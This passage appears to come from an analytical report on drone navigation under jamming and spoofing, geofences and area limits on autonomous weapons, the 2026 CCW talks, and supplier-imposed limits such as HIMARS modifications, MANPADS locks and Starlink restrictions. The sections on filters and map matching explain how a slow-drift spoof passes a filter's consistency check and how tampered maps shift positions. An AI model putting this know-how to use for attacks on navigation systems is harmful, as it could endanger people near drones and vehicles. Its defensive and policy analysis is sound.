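where the a's describe how that source appears at each element. Setting all the weights to zero satisfies any number of such equations but also silences the satellites. An array has a useful solution for certain only when there are fewer equations than weights, so N elements can suppress at most N − 1 directions. Two elements can cancel one jammer, four can cancel three, and an enemy who wants to defeat a larger array has to add transmitters in more places.

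The war in Ukraine has driven up the number of elements in these antenna arrays. Ukrainian specialists who examine downed Russian long-range drones have reported arrays growing from four elements to eight and, by 2025, to sixteen. These reports come from one side and do not show how well the arrays work. An array also loses signals from satellites close to a direction it is suppressing, and a jammer carried by an aircraft can appear in the same part of the sky as the satellites.

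A processor that looks for strong interference will not find the faint spoofing signals used in a gradual takeover, but it can use the antenna array to compare the directions signals come from. Genuine signals come from satellites spread across the sky, while false signals from a single transmitter all arrive from the same direction. Sathaye and colleagues warn that suppressing a false signal by its direction may fail when an attacker uses several transmitters.

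Small drones have limited room for an antenna array. Designers usually place elements about half a wavelength apart, or 9.5 centimetres for the main GPS signal. A square array of sixteen is well over 30 centimetres on each side, which fits on the back of a long-range attack drone but not on a folding quadcopter. Each element also needs its own receiving channel, and the processor must keep recalculating the weights as the drone turns.

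### Measuring motion on board

An inertial sensor unit contains accelerometers, which measure changes in speed, and gyroscopes, which measure rotation. From a known starting point, the drone can add up its movements to calculate its position, without relying on an outside signal that an enemy could jam or forge.

The weakness is that small errors accumulate. If an accelerometer reads too high by a constant amount a, the error in speed after a time t is at, and the error in position is

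e = ½at²

An uncorrected acceleration error of 0.0098 metres per second squared, one thousandth of the acceleration of gravity, causes a position error of 18 metres after a minute and about 1.8 kilometres after ten minutes.

Gyroscope errors are worse over longer periods. A gyroscope that drifts at a rate ω gradually makes the drone's estimate of which way is down less accurate, so part of gravity appears as sideways acceleration. The resulting position error, gωt³/6, grows with the cube of time. The second column below assumes a drift of 10 degrees an hour, which is modest for a cheap sensor.

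| Time without correction | Accelerometer error of one thousandth of gravity | Gyroscope drift of 10 degrees an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 4 m | 2 m |
| 1 minute | 18 m | 17 m |
| 3 minutes | 159 m | 460 m |
| 10 minutes | 1.8 km | 17 km |

Published figures for real equipment are similar over short periods. Sathaye and colleagues cite position errors of up to 26 metres in a minute for a good commercial sensor, and say the open-source autopilot on their test drones holds an accurate position without satellites for about ten seconds.

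Ordinary autopilots use satellite positions to estimate and correct these errors in flight. If those positions are spoofed, the software miscorrects the inertial sensors, and the error remains after the spoofing stops. A drone would do better to set its sensor corrections before entering a contested area and not update them there.

### Matching the ground to a map

A camera can provide a new position fix without radio. The drone photographs the ground, finds the matching place in a stored aerial or satellite image, and reads off the coordinates. Cruise missiles have done this near their targets since the 1980s, and a small computer can now do the matching.

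A stored image of a corridor 200 kilometres long and 5 kilometres wide, at one pixel per square metre, contains a billion pixels, which fit on a cheap memory card. Accuracy depends on the camera pointing where the software assumes. At a height of 500 metres, an unnoticed tilt of one degree moves the apparent position by about 9 metres, and three degrees by about 26. Any misplacement of the stored image adds to that error, so a very sharp camera does little for accuracy if the map is a few metres out.

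The method needs ground with recognisable features. Water has no fixed features, and snow, ploughing and shellfire change those on land. An ordinary camera captures little at night, and a thermal image may not resemble a daytime satellite picture. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour could go without a fix for ten minutes while crossing a 30-kilometre reservoir.

Each gap also makes the next match less reliable, because the drone has to search a larger area. With an inertial error of 18 metres, it searches about 1,000 square metres. With an error of 1.8 kilometres, it searches about 10 square kilometres, ten thousand times as much, and similar housing estates or field patterns may appear more than once in that area. Matching software returns the best match it finds, which may be wrong. The drone should therefore reject any match outside the circle that its inertial sensors allow, and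 require a second match that agrees with the first.

Matching the ground to a stored map image is the hardest position source to spoof, because an enemy cannot easily fake a landscape from a distance. But the coordinates come from the map, so if someone shifts the stored image 3 kilometres east before launch, every match will succeed and every position will be 3 kilometres wrong. Like the firmware, the map and the fence boundaries therefore need digital signatures that the drone checks.

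### Comparing the sources

Most autopilots combine their sensors in a filter, a program that predicts the next position from the drone's motion and then adjusts the prediction towards each new measurement. The filter can also detect errors. It takes the difference between the measured position z and the predicted position x̂, and divides by σ, the size of the difference it would normally expect:

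q = (z − x̂)²/σ²

If q exceeds a threshold, the filter ignores the measurement. With σ at 5 metres and a threshold of 9, it rejects any jump of more than 15 metres.

A slow drift can go undetected. Suppose an attacker moves the false position by 1 metre every second, and the filter moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards each new measurement. The gap between prediction and measurement grows to 5 metres and stays there, because the filter's estimate is then also moving by 1 metre a second. At 5 metres, q is 1, which ordinary noise also produces. After 20 minutes the computed position is 1.2 kilometres wrong and the filter has rejected nothing. Sathaye and colleagues found in their experiments that a spoofer could avoid detection by controlling the error it introduced.

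The designer cannot simply lower the threshold, because that causes more false alarms. If the noise follows a bell curve, a difference of more than three times σ occurs by chance about once in 370 checks, or every six minutes at one check a second. A threshold of five times σ reduces false alarms to about one in 20 days, but lets a jump of 25 metres pass. For a hobby drone, a false alarm means an unnecessary landing. A weapon that refuses to arm after each alarm would be useless at three times σ, and its owners would soon raise the threshold.

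A receiver can detect some false signals by checking the signals themselves. The European Union suggests watching for abnormal radio power, sudden changes in the measurements, and signs of a second, weaker copy of a satellite's signal beneath the one the receiver is following. A receiver using five or more satellites can also test whether its measured distances to them agree, which exposes a single false satellite but not a complete set made to fit together. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) describes simple signal and sensor checks as light enough for small drones but less effective against stealthy spoofing.

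A better test compares the satellite position with a source it has not corrected. If the drone lets its inertial sensors run alone for 30 seconds, the cheap sensors in the table accumulate about 7 metres of error. A faked position drifting at 1 metre per second moves 30 metres in that time, which is enough to notice. But if each new comparison starts from the last satellite position, any error the previous one missed carries over, so a slower drift can pass every test and still add up.

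*Spoofing-Resilient LiDAR-GPS Factor Graph Localization with Chimera Authentication* (Dai, Mina and colleagues, 2023) fills the gap by combining Chimera with lidar, a laser scanner that measures a vehicle's movement by comparing successive scans of its surroundings. The software starts from a position that Chimera has verified, and for the next three minutes it compares the measured distance to each satellite with the lidar's record of the vehicle's movement. When the differences become too large, it recalculates the recent route without GPS and ignores GPS from then on.

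In their tests, the position error stayed under 5 metres without an attack, and during an attack it did not exceed the lidar's drift. The lidar recordings came from real cars, but the researchers simulated the satellite signals and left out the receiver's clock error, which an attacker could exploit. A car's lidar can also measure nearby walls and kerbs, while a lidar on a drone 300 metres above farmland would have much less to measure. Combining sensors does not by itself protect a vehicle. Dai and colleagues cite a 2020 attack on software that combined GPS with lidar and other sensors. The attack caused dangerous driving within two minutes in 97 per cent of cases.

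### Testing the signal with an unexpected manoeuvre

SemperFi, a receiver built by Sathaye and colleagues, identifies false satellite signals by moving the drone. When it detects two versions of a signal, it can't assume that the stronger one is false, so the drone stops, disconnects its satellite receiver from its navigation, and flies a random series of turns for 10 to 20 seconds. An attacker who did not expect the turns will keep sending signals for the old path. If the satellite track and the inertial track disagree by more than 5 metres, the receiver is following the false signal. Software then builds a copy of that signal and subtracts it from everything the antenna receives, repeating this until the genuine signal is the stronger one.

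In most tests, SemperFi recovered the position to within 20 metres. In one moving scenario, the recovered path was on average 10 metres off east–west and 3 metres off north–south. When the attack falsified only the height, the error was 108 metres. The team mainly used recorded or simulated signals fed through cables, and flew the manoeuvre with real drones. They had to switch off the autopilot's response to suspect satellite data, which would have landed the drone before the manoeuvre was over.

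Sathaye and colleagues do not report how often SemperFi detects an attack or raises a false alarm, so its reliability over many flights is unknown. Full recovery could take about 26 seconds on a small computer like those some drones carry. SemperFi also loses accuracy when the false signals are much stronger than the real ones. An attacker who tracked the drone closely enough could in principle copy its turns, though the team considers this hard to do in time. The manoeuvre needs no extra hardware beyond the computer, but a fixed-wing munition cannot stop in the air, and turning at random over a defended area is dangerous for any drone.

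### How long the error stays bounded

A drone can limit the position error an adversary causes by combining an authenticated ranging signal, an accurate clock to expose relays, and inertial sensors that run on from the last verified position. The error can then be no larger than the error in that position plus the inertial drift since then. With the cheap sensors in the table and a check every three minutes, as in the slow version of Chimera, that comes to roughly 620 metres. With a check every six seconds, it would be no larger than the normal error of satellite navigation. An antenna array lets the checks continue for longer under jamming.

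No civil drone can have this combination yet, because Chimera is still experimental and Galileo's encrypted service is still being tested. Military receivers come closest, for forces that have them.

Jamming stops the checks, and the position error starts to grow. A weapon restricted to a circle with a radius of 5 kilometres can allow for the error by staying at least that far inside the edge. With the sensors in the table, the error reaches 5 kilometres after a little over six minutes, and the weapon could then be outside the circle even if its estimated position is at the centre. Sensors ten times as accurate extend this only to about 14 minutes, because the error from the gyroscopes grows so quickly. Many loitering munitions fly for longer than that, and an enemy may be able to jam for hours.

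Image matching can reset the accumulated position error at each reliable fix, and it is the only one of these methods that a small-drone maker can add today without help from a government or satellite operator. It limits the error less dependably, though, because nobody can guarantee that a match is right, and matching may be unavailable at night or over water just when satellite signals are missing too.

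These limits also have to be based on a sensor's worst error, but manufacturers usually quote typical errors. Vibration, temperature and months in storage all increase the error, so a designer who relies on the data sheet will set the allowance too small. Every method here also assumes that nobody has altered the receiver, the clock or the stored map before launch.

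## Area limits on weapons that choose their own targets

Armed forces marked areas for attack on maps long before weapons could store them. An officer draws the area, tells other units what they may do in it, and relies on the people who fire to respect its boundaries. A weapon that chooses its own targets must store the area as coordinates, and it can apply them only as accurately as it can determine its own position. Even if its position is exact, the weapon lacks the judgement of a pilot, who can look at what is in the area and decide not to attack.

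### Kill boxes and engagement areas

A kill box has edges on the ground and a floor and ceiling in the air. US forces use it to let aircraft and artillery attack quickly in the same place without hitting their own side. Under US joint doctrine, the commander whose operation the attacks support sets up the box after consulting the other headquarters it affects, including the one that controls the airspace. Planners often build it from cells of a standard grid, the smallest of which measure five minutes of latitude by five of longitude. At 35 degrees north, one of these is about 9.3 by 7.6 kilometres, or 70 square kilometres.

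Inside a "blue" kill box, aircraft can attack ground targets without coordinating each attack with the headquarters that set up the box, which saves time. A "purple" kill box also allows artillery and rocket fire, and its rules keep aircraft and shells apart by height, time or distance. Crews must still identify each target, follow their rules of engagement and obey the laws of war. The commander can also mark no-fire areas inside the box, for example around a hospital.

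The order that creates a kill box gives its start and end times. The commander can close the box early, for example if friendly troops are about to enter, and can reopen or cancel it. Headquarters sends these changes by radio or data link, so a cancellation works only if everyone who might fire receives it.

An engagement area is a place, such as a valley floor, where a commander plans to trap an enemy force and destroy it with all available weapons. A company commander might give each platoon part of the valley to cover and tell them to open fire when the leading vehicle reaches a bridge. The area lasts as long as the plan does, and the commander ends the shooting with an order to cease fire.

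Neither arrangement needs any software in the weapon. A cockpit display may show the edges of a kill box, but an ordinary bomb dropped a kilometre outside it will still explode. If an operator loads the same coordinates into a weapon that searches for its own targets, the weapon can attack as freely as a pilot could, but without the checks a pilot must make. If the commander closes the box, a munition without a radio link also can't receive the update.

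### Weapons that search an area

The Harpy, an Israeli anti-radar weapon, is an early example of a munition with a programmed search area, which its crew choose before launch. It flies there, circles and searches for radar signals that match those in its memory, then dives on the source. If it finds none before its flight time runs out, it destroys itself.

A search area determines where a munition searches, but it does not necessarily act as a geofence. The munition's receiver can pick up a radar from many kilometres away, so without a boundary check the munition could leave the area to attack a source outside it. To make the area act as a limit, a designer has to add that check and choose which position to compare with the boundary. If the software checks only the munition's own position, the munition may start a dive inside the area and hit something beyond the edge.

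Unless something else ends the search, the approval lasts as long as the munition can stay in the air. An officer who approves a six-hour search at noon is making a decision about whoever will be there at 6 p.m. Some of the munitions in Bode and Watts's survey could search for that long. Bode and Watts were particularly concerned about loitering munitions in populated areas, where the people present can change within minutes.

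Most of the AI guidance now in use in Ukraine relies much less on area limits. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, an operator usually finds and marks the target, and software steers the drone for the final seconds, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy. Because a person has chosen the specific target, the boundary is only a secondary safeguard. It matters much more when the person chooses only a place and a type of target.

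Ukraine has reportedly tested the second arrangement. *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, by craigssmith, discusses a New Scientist report of a battlefield trial about two years earlier. Operators launched quadcopters towards the front, where the drones switched to a mode in which they searched a defined area and attacked what they found, with no video feed and no way for anyone to intervene. The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, an entrepreneur whose drone company gives him a commercial interest in the technology. The Los Angeles Times article *U.N. warns of ‘moral red line’ on killer robots* describes the trial as a one-off experiment that killed Russian soldiers.

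According to craigssmith, the operator in effect "decides that anything the machine identifies inside this box may be attacked". The box compensates for the software's inability to tell a soldier from a medic, or a military truck from a civilian one, which is the hardest technical problem for such a weapon. This inability matters less on a depopulated stretch of the front, where a commander can assume that almost anyone moving is hostile.

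### Tanks in an empty area, trucks in a shared one

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, tested how far experts would accept this reasoning. *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun, 2024) reports a two-day exercise in January 2024 with 22 experts, among them military lawyers and government advisers from six continents. They assessed an imaginary loitering munition, the Alpha-100, which could search 20 square kilometres for two hours and carried a 20-kilogram payload. A circle of that area has a radius of about 2.5 kilometres.

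In the basic version, the Alpha-100 searched for enemy tanks in an area with no civilians. The area also had no communications, so nobody could supervise the weapon after launch. Most participants found this tolerable. They reasoned that a tank is a military target by its nature and will still be one two hours later, so a person can make the legal judgement well in advance. Some would have limited the weapon to targets that were large, stationary and of significant military value. A few objected to any attack on a crewed tank, because they considered it dehumanising for such a weapon to harm people even indirectly.

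In another version, the weapon searched for pick-up trucks that the enemy was using for military purposes, in an area where civilians might be present. The search area and time limit were the same, but every participant wanted much stricter controls. More than half thought that nobody should ever design or use an autonomous weapon to attack objects like these trucks, which are lawful targets only because of their use, location or purpose. The same truck can carry ammunition in the morning and vegetables in the afternoon. Some participants also doubted that software could tell a mounted gun from a civilian object of similar shape.

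Others rejected a total ban and proposed tight limits on the surroundings, duration and scale of an attack. Some of them wanted to exclude any area where civilians might be present. For both groups, whether an area was acceptable depended on what was in it and what the weapon was meant to target.

Bruun notes that most participants were lawyers specialising in the laws of war, so ethical and human rights arguments may have received less attention. The exercise shows where informed people disagree, but not how common each view is among governments or officers.

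### The Pentagon's rule on time and place

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2023 policy on autonomy in weapons, already limits area by requiring a weapon to stop or get further human input if it can't keep to the time and place its commander and operator intended.

The directive does not set a maximum area or duration, or require a geofence. Relying on limited fuel instead would confine a weapon poorly. A munition that flies at 100 kilometres an hour for 20 minutes can get 33 kilometres from its launcher, so it could come down anywhere in a circle of about 3,500 square kilometres. Getting further human input requires a communications link, which jamming may have cut. A weapon designed to work without a link can only end the engagement.

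The rule limits the weapon only to what the commander intends. A weapon that attacks everything it recognises in a city district would comply if the commander had intended that and the weapon stayed within the district. Other parts of the directive and the laws of war would have to prevent such an attack. The directive also requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which craigssmith calls elastic enough to cover judgement at the level of the mission.

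The presidential memorandum's 90-day deadline for updating the directive passed on 3 September 2026. The memorandum also requires a review every year after that. An October article in Hindustan Times still described the directive by its existing definition and mentioned no replacement.

### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian fixed-wing drones flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia without transmitting radio signals. Their operators had launched them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line and had no link to them afterwards. One drone missed whatever it was aiming at, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. A 19-year-old accounting student and two men, aged 41 and 48, died of their injuries.

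The fullest account is a New York Times investigation published on 24 August, which Hindustan Times summarises. Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators told the New York Times that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer sold to students and developers from $249, in two of the drones. Its contents were not encrypted, so specialists could read the terrain images it used for navigation and the code listing the targets the drone was trained to attack. They concluded that the software had most likely chosen the station's propane tanks as its target.

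Most of this evidence comes from one side in the war, which has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. But the missing antennas and the stored code are physical evidence, which is harder to dispute than a witness's impression. It is less certain what the drone was aiming at when it hit the wall, since investigators inferred this from the categories in its software. Kateryna Bondar, of the American think tank CSIS, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with fully autonomous targeting. KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026), reporting from Geneva in November, still described humans as being in control of the drones in current wars, if very remotely.

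The operators sent the drones to a site in one part of the city, where civilians go, and could choose the day and time. Choosing the place did not determine which object a drone would attack, or whether it should hold off because people were nearby. The operators could not call off the attack once the drones were on their way.

Hindustan Times' description of the recovered software mentions navigation images and target categories but no boundary, so it is unclear whether the drones had any limit beyond their destination. A geofence might have kept a lost drone from attacking another district, but it would probably not have saved the three people who died. A circle with a radius of 200 metres around a petrol station covers nearly 13 hectares of city, including homes. A smaller circle would not have prevented the miss either, because a boundary cannot make a weapon hit what it aims at. To allow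 for misses, a planner has to leave a margin between the edge of the approved area and the nearest people, and cities often have no room for one.

Like the pick-up trucks in SIPRI's exercise, the petrol station could be a lawful target only because of how the enemy used it or meant to use it. A classifier that recognises propane tanks can't determine whether the enemy buys the gas.

An observer on the ground could not have told this weapon apart from one with last-mile autonomy, because both can have the same airframe, camera and computer. Any rule that allows one and bans the other, or that limits the area of use, would depend on evidence like the unencrypted module, which investigators usually get only after a strike. A manufacturer could remove that evidence by encrypting the software.

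### The draft rules in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that bans or restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively injurious. A group of governmental experts worked from 2024 to 2026 on the elements of a possible agreement. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block a text.

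GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December 2025 on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), contained three measures that bear on area limits. States should restrict the scale of an operation, including its "geographical scope", duration, types of targets and number of engagements. They should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. They should also "limit the operation of LAWS to a defined perimeter" and use the weapons only against military objects. The draft used "should" for all three measures, but its ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit was unconditional.

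The text changed several times before the group adopted its final report in September 2026. Judging by the traces left in statements and working papers, the answer differs for each measure.

| Measure in the December 2025 draft | What happened to it by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Restrict geographical scope, duration, targets and number of engagements | Probably still in the July draft; its place in the final report is unconfirmed |
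| Stop the weapon from changing its own mission parameters | Still in the text on 4 September, hours before adoption |
| Confine operation to a defined perimeter, and to military objects | Restriction on targets removed by July; the perimeter probably went with it |

In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August, the International Committee of the Red Cross objected that the July draft no longer restricted targets to inherently military ones. It identified the December paragraph that had contained this restriction and asked states to put the restriction back. The same paragraph had contained the perimeter. The July draft listed four measures where the December text had five, which suggests that the whole paragraph had been removed, although the drafters could have moved the perimeter elsewhere.

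The ICRC urged states to keep the four remaining measures, which probably included the restriction on scale. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists late deletions, including references to ethics, predictability, reliability and the design of weapons. Geographical scope is not on the list, but the list is short, so this is only weak evidence that it survived.

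The rule on mission parameters has better support. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked for the final text to keep assurances that only a human could change a weapon's target and mission parameters. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Türkiye said on 4 September that it understood the paragraph concerned to allow autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", including for navigation and self-protection.

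If states count the boundary as a mission parameter, this rule would protect it from changes by the weapon's own software. False satellite signals could still shift the boundary without changing any parameter.

Area limits also depend on how the text characterises autonomous weapons. According to the transcript, the chair recorded that a weapon still counts as autonomous if it selects objects from a category or class of targets. A state therefore can't exempt a weapon from the text by restricting it to tanks. On this reading, the text would also have covered the drones over Zaporizhzhia.

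The chair dates the adoption to Friday 4 September, while Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* and Human Rights Watch place it in the early hours of the 5th. The dates probably differ because the chair had proposed that evening to "stop the clock", a diplomatic convention. Reuters describes the text as non-binding and reports that the United States wanted flexibility on human judgement. Russia said the following week that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. If that view prevailed, each government would set its own limits on the area in which these weapons may operate.

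The treaty's review conference met from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the text. Human Rights Watch reported that by September 76 states had supported negotiations on binding rules, including 70 of the treaty's parties, a majority. KPBS reports that Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and that the United States proposed five years of discussion on optional guidelines. Negotiators reached agreement at about 4.30 on the morning of Saturday 21 November.

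Anews reports that, under the compromise, a group of experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations rejected "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief called the compromise a significant achievement, but the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty.

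### How much control a boundary gives

The case for area limits is that people can assess a place more reliably than a weapon can identify a person. Before launch, an officer can study recent images of a few square kilometres, ask troops nearby who lives there and mark the buildings to avoid. A record of the decision lets investigators ask later who approved the area and on what information. A boundary also works without a radio link and can limit where harm occurs if the targeting software fails.

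The main objection is that coordinates contain no information about who is inside them. This matters even if the software's error rate never changes. Suppose an area contains T enemy tanks and C civilian vehicles, and the software recognises a share s of the tanks and mistakes a share f of the civilian vehicles for tanks. The share of its identifications that are wrong is

fC / (fC + sT)

Suppose an area contains 10 tanks, and the weapon's software correctly identifies 85 per cent of tanks but mistakes 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks. On an almost empty stretch of front with five civilian vehicles, it makes on average 8.5 correct identifications and 0.1 false ones, so about one in 86 is wrong. In an area of the same size around a town with 1,000 civilian vehicles, it makes on average 8.5 correct identifications and 20 false ones, so about 70 per cent are wrong. A test report that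 gives the weapon's accuracy as a single figure would not show this difference.

An officer can avoid the second case by choosing an empty area, but it has to stay empty. Suppose civilian vehicles drive in straight lines at speed v, with n of them in each square kilometre, and the weapon searches a circle of radius r for a time T. A vehicle will be in the circle at some point if it starts inside it, or if it starts in a strip as wide as the circle and as long as the distance it drives. The expected number of vehicles the weapon could meet is therefore

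N = n(πr² + 2rvT)

For the Alpha-100's 2.5-kilometre radius and two-hour search, with traffic at 30 kilometres an hour, the first term is about 20 square kilometres and the second is 300. For every vehicle an officer could have seen at launch, another 15 would arrive during the search. Real traffic follows roads and may stop near the fighting, but the formula shows why a survey before launch goes out of date so quickly.

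In this example, shortening the search helps more than shrinking the area. Halving the radius cuts the area to a quarter but only halves the arrivals. Cutting the search from two hours to ten minutes reduces arrivals from 300 to 25, and the total by a factor of about seven. An area limit without a short time limit gives little control wherever civilians can drive in, so the December draft was right to list duration beside geographical scope. A long search may be acceptable in a fenced military base or on the open sea far from shipping lanes, where n is close to zero.

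The choice of target can make up for some of the uncertainty. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. A missile launcher or a warship does not change back in this way, which is why the ICRC wants autonomous weapons restricted to inherently military objects. The approval given at launch is then more likely to still be valid when the weapon strikes, though the software can still mistake something else for a launcher.

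Area limits do less to justify weapons that target people. A soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender is legally protected from attack, and can gain that protection a second before the weapon strikes, even in an area with no civilians. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of breaking the law, and wants this use banned.

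Civilians who can't or won't leave an approved search area keep their protection under the laws of war. Officers can still be tempted to treat everyone who stays there as an enemy once a headquarters has approved the area, particularly after a warning to leave. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also forbids an attacker to treat several separate military targets in a town as a single one. Approving an area for a search doesn't make the area itself a target, and a person still has to judge whether attacks on what the weapon may find there would be lawful.

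Supporters can answer that users of many existing weapons also don't know exactly whom they will hit. A gunner who shells a wood seldom sees who is in it, and the attack's legality depends on what the commander could reasonably have expected. They can argue that an autonomous weapon limited to a small area and a short time is no worse, and may be better if it fires only when it recognises a tank. The comparison holds for a search of a few minutes over ground that someone has just observed. It weakens as the search gets longer, because shells land within a minute or two and the gunner can stop firing.

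Some opponents object to these weapons however small the area. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told KPBS that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is "not something that you can fix with better technology". If it is wrong for a machine to choose a human being to kill, a geofence makes this happen less often but does not make it less wrong. People who object mainly to errors have more reason to accept area limits, but only if someone has checked what is inside the area, and only for as long as that check remains good.

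## Location limits controlled by the supplier

Suppliers sometimes limit where other people's weapons work, whereas an officer who draws a kill box limits their own side's fire. Suppliers do this to keep a war from spreading or to keep the weapons away from terrorists, as DJI did with its zones over Iraq and Syria. A government can alter a weapon before delivering it, and a company that runs a satellite network can change its service at any time during the war.

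### HIMARS launchers without their longest-range missile

By November 2022 the United States had sent or promised Ukraine 38 HIMARS, truck-mounted launchers whose guided rockets reach about 70 kilometres. Ukraine also wanted ATACMS, a ballistic missile that the launcher can normally fire up to 300 kilometres. In December the Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon had modified the launchers so that they could not fire any version of ATACMS, according to The War Zone's *Ukrainian HIMARS Can’t Fire Long Range ATACMS Missiles*. American officials wanted to reduce the risk of a wider war, and some feared that Ukraine might break its promise not to hit Russian territory with American weapons. The change also prevented Ukraine from using the launchers to fire ATACMS supplied by any of the eight other countries that had the missile.

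The modification blocked a type of missile regardless of the launcher's location. A launcher 20 kilometres behind the front could hit targets up to 50 kilometres past the front with rockets, compared with 280 kilometres with the longest-range ATACMS. A launcher near the Russian border could still fire rockets into Russia. The block also kept Ukraine from using the missile against distant targets in occupied Crimea, even though American policy allowed Ukraine to attack them.

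The Pentagon would not say what it had changed. The launchers may have been physically altered in small ways, or their software may have lacked the necessary functions. The War Zone speculated that the software might also reject target coordinates inside Russia, which would be a true geofence, but nobody has confirmed this. It is also unclear how easily a technician could have reversed the modification.

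Ukraine first fired ATACMS in October 2023, so at least some of its launchers could use the missile by then. Michigan Public (2024) reported that in May 2024 the Biden administration let Ukraine use certain American weapons against Russian forces attacking from across the border near Kharkiv, but kept the ban on firing ATACMS into Russia. President Biden lifted that ban that November. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon had again been blocking such strikes through an approval procedure. Washington could change its permission in a day, but changing any launcher it had modified would have required new software or a visit from a technician.

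### Missiles that stop working outside the war zone

A MANPADS is an anti-aircraft missile that one person can carry and that can shoot down a military helicopter or an airliner. The United States gave several hundred of its own version, the Stinger, to Afghan resistance groups in the 1980s. It later offered $100,000 or more for each missile returned but recovered only a few dozen, according to Small Arms Survey's *MANPADS Proliferation Reduction by Design* (2015). When Syrian rebels wanted such missiles a generation later, analysts proposed building a lock into them.

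In 2012, Anthony Cordesman of the think tank CSIS suggested a small chip that would read the weapon's location and disable it in the wrong area. He also suggested a clock that would disable the weapon on a set date unless someone entered a code to extend its life. The Daily Beast lists two other ideas: a remote kill switch and a missile that stays locked until an outside authority enables it.

The closest working model for supplier-controlled limits is the permissive action link, which prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. In its simplest form, according to Small Arms Survey, it consists of two tamper-proof boxes. One holds encrypted data and releases it only when it receives the right key. The other, buried in the weapon, decrypts the data. Removing the lock does not help a thief, because the weapon needs the data that passes through it.

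A location check is difficult on a Stinger because its battery supplies power for only 45 seconds once the soldier activates it. Soldiers train to activate the missile, track the target and fire within ten seconds. A satellite receiver that has been switched off for months must first collect the satellites' orbit data, which GPS repeats every 30 seconds. The missile could run out of power before the receiver had a position (Fortune, 2016). A second battery could keep the receiver running, but someone would have to recharge it and keep the missile where it could receive satellite signals.

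A timer needs neither a position nor a radio signal, so jamming cannot affect it. But the war may last longer than the timer, and then the supplier has to issue new codes or take the missiles back to a depot. American soldiers already take the device that identifies friendly aircraft back to headquarters every few days for new codes. Rebels without a secure headquarters would find this harder. A location lock has another weakness, because an area large enough to cover the fighting around a city probably includes the city's airport.

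Robert Drolet, a retired general who managed the Stinger programme in the late 1980s, told PBS that supplying locked missiles to Syrian rebels was "too risky", because a failure would put the most effective weapon of its kind into the wrong hands. He also doubted that engineers could finish a lock in time. Aram Nerguizian of CSIS expected whoever captured the missiles to quickly disable or spoof the chips.

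Whether these objections are decisive depends on what the government would do without a lock. If it would send the missile anyway, a weak lock is better than none. But Drolet was comparing locked missiles with sending no missiles, and a government that trusts a lock may supply weapons it would otherwise have kept.

States in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group, have agreed to put launch controls into newly designed MANPADS as the technology becomes available, provided that lawful users lose no effectiveness. Any producer can decide that these conditions have not yet been met. Small Arms Survey found no model with a secure lock in 2015, and Fortune reported no known examples a year later.

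The CIA worked on a way to restrict missiles given to allies "to a particular time and a particular place". The Business Standard's *CIA devised way to restrict missiles given to allies* covers the agency documents that describe the method. WikiLeaks published them in 2017 under the wrong label, so few people noticed them until the security researcher Jos Wetzels did. There is no public evidence that the CIA ever supplied a missile with this system.

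### Starlink and the two armies

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, has carried much of the Ukrainian army's communications since 2022. SpaceX decides where it offers service, so the edge of Starlink's coverage works like a geofence for drones steered over it. A drone that crosses that edge loses contact with its pilot.

Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk claimed that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off Starlink coverage near Crimea in 2022, as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet. Isaacson later corrected this, saying that there had been no coverage there and that Musk had refused an urgent request to provide it. The drones failed in both versions, but only the first has Musk taking away a service that Ukraine already had. In 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered coverage cut off in autumn 2022 in parts of the Kherson region that Ukraine was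 trying to retake. SpaceX disputed the report.

Coverage limits could not keep Starlink from the Russian army, because both armies were using it along the same front. Although Starlink has never been officially sold in Russia, Russian troops obtained terminals through third countries and registered them in other people's names. By the end of 2025 they were fitting the terminals to drones that could strike 80 kilometres behind the lines, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). SpaceX blocked the service in Russia itself but left it on in much of the occupied territory, partly because Ukraine had asked it to.

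In early 2026 SpaceX and Ukraine therefore added two limits that did not depend on location alone. Starlink terminals lost their connection above a certain speed, which The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions* put at roughly 75 to 90 kilometres an hour, just below the cruising speed of the Russian drones. Ukraine also created a register of terminals, and from 5 February unregistered ones stopped working.

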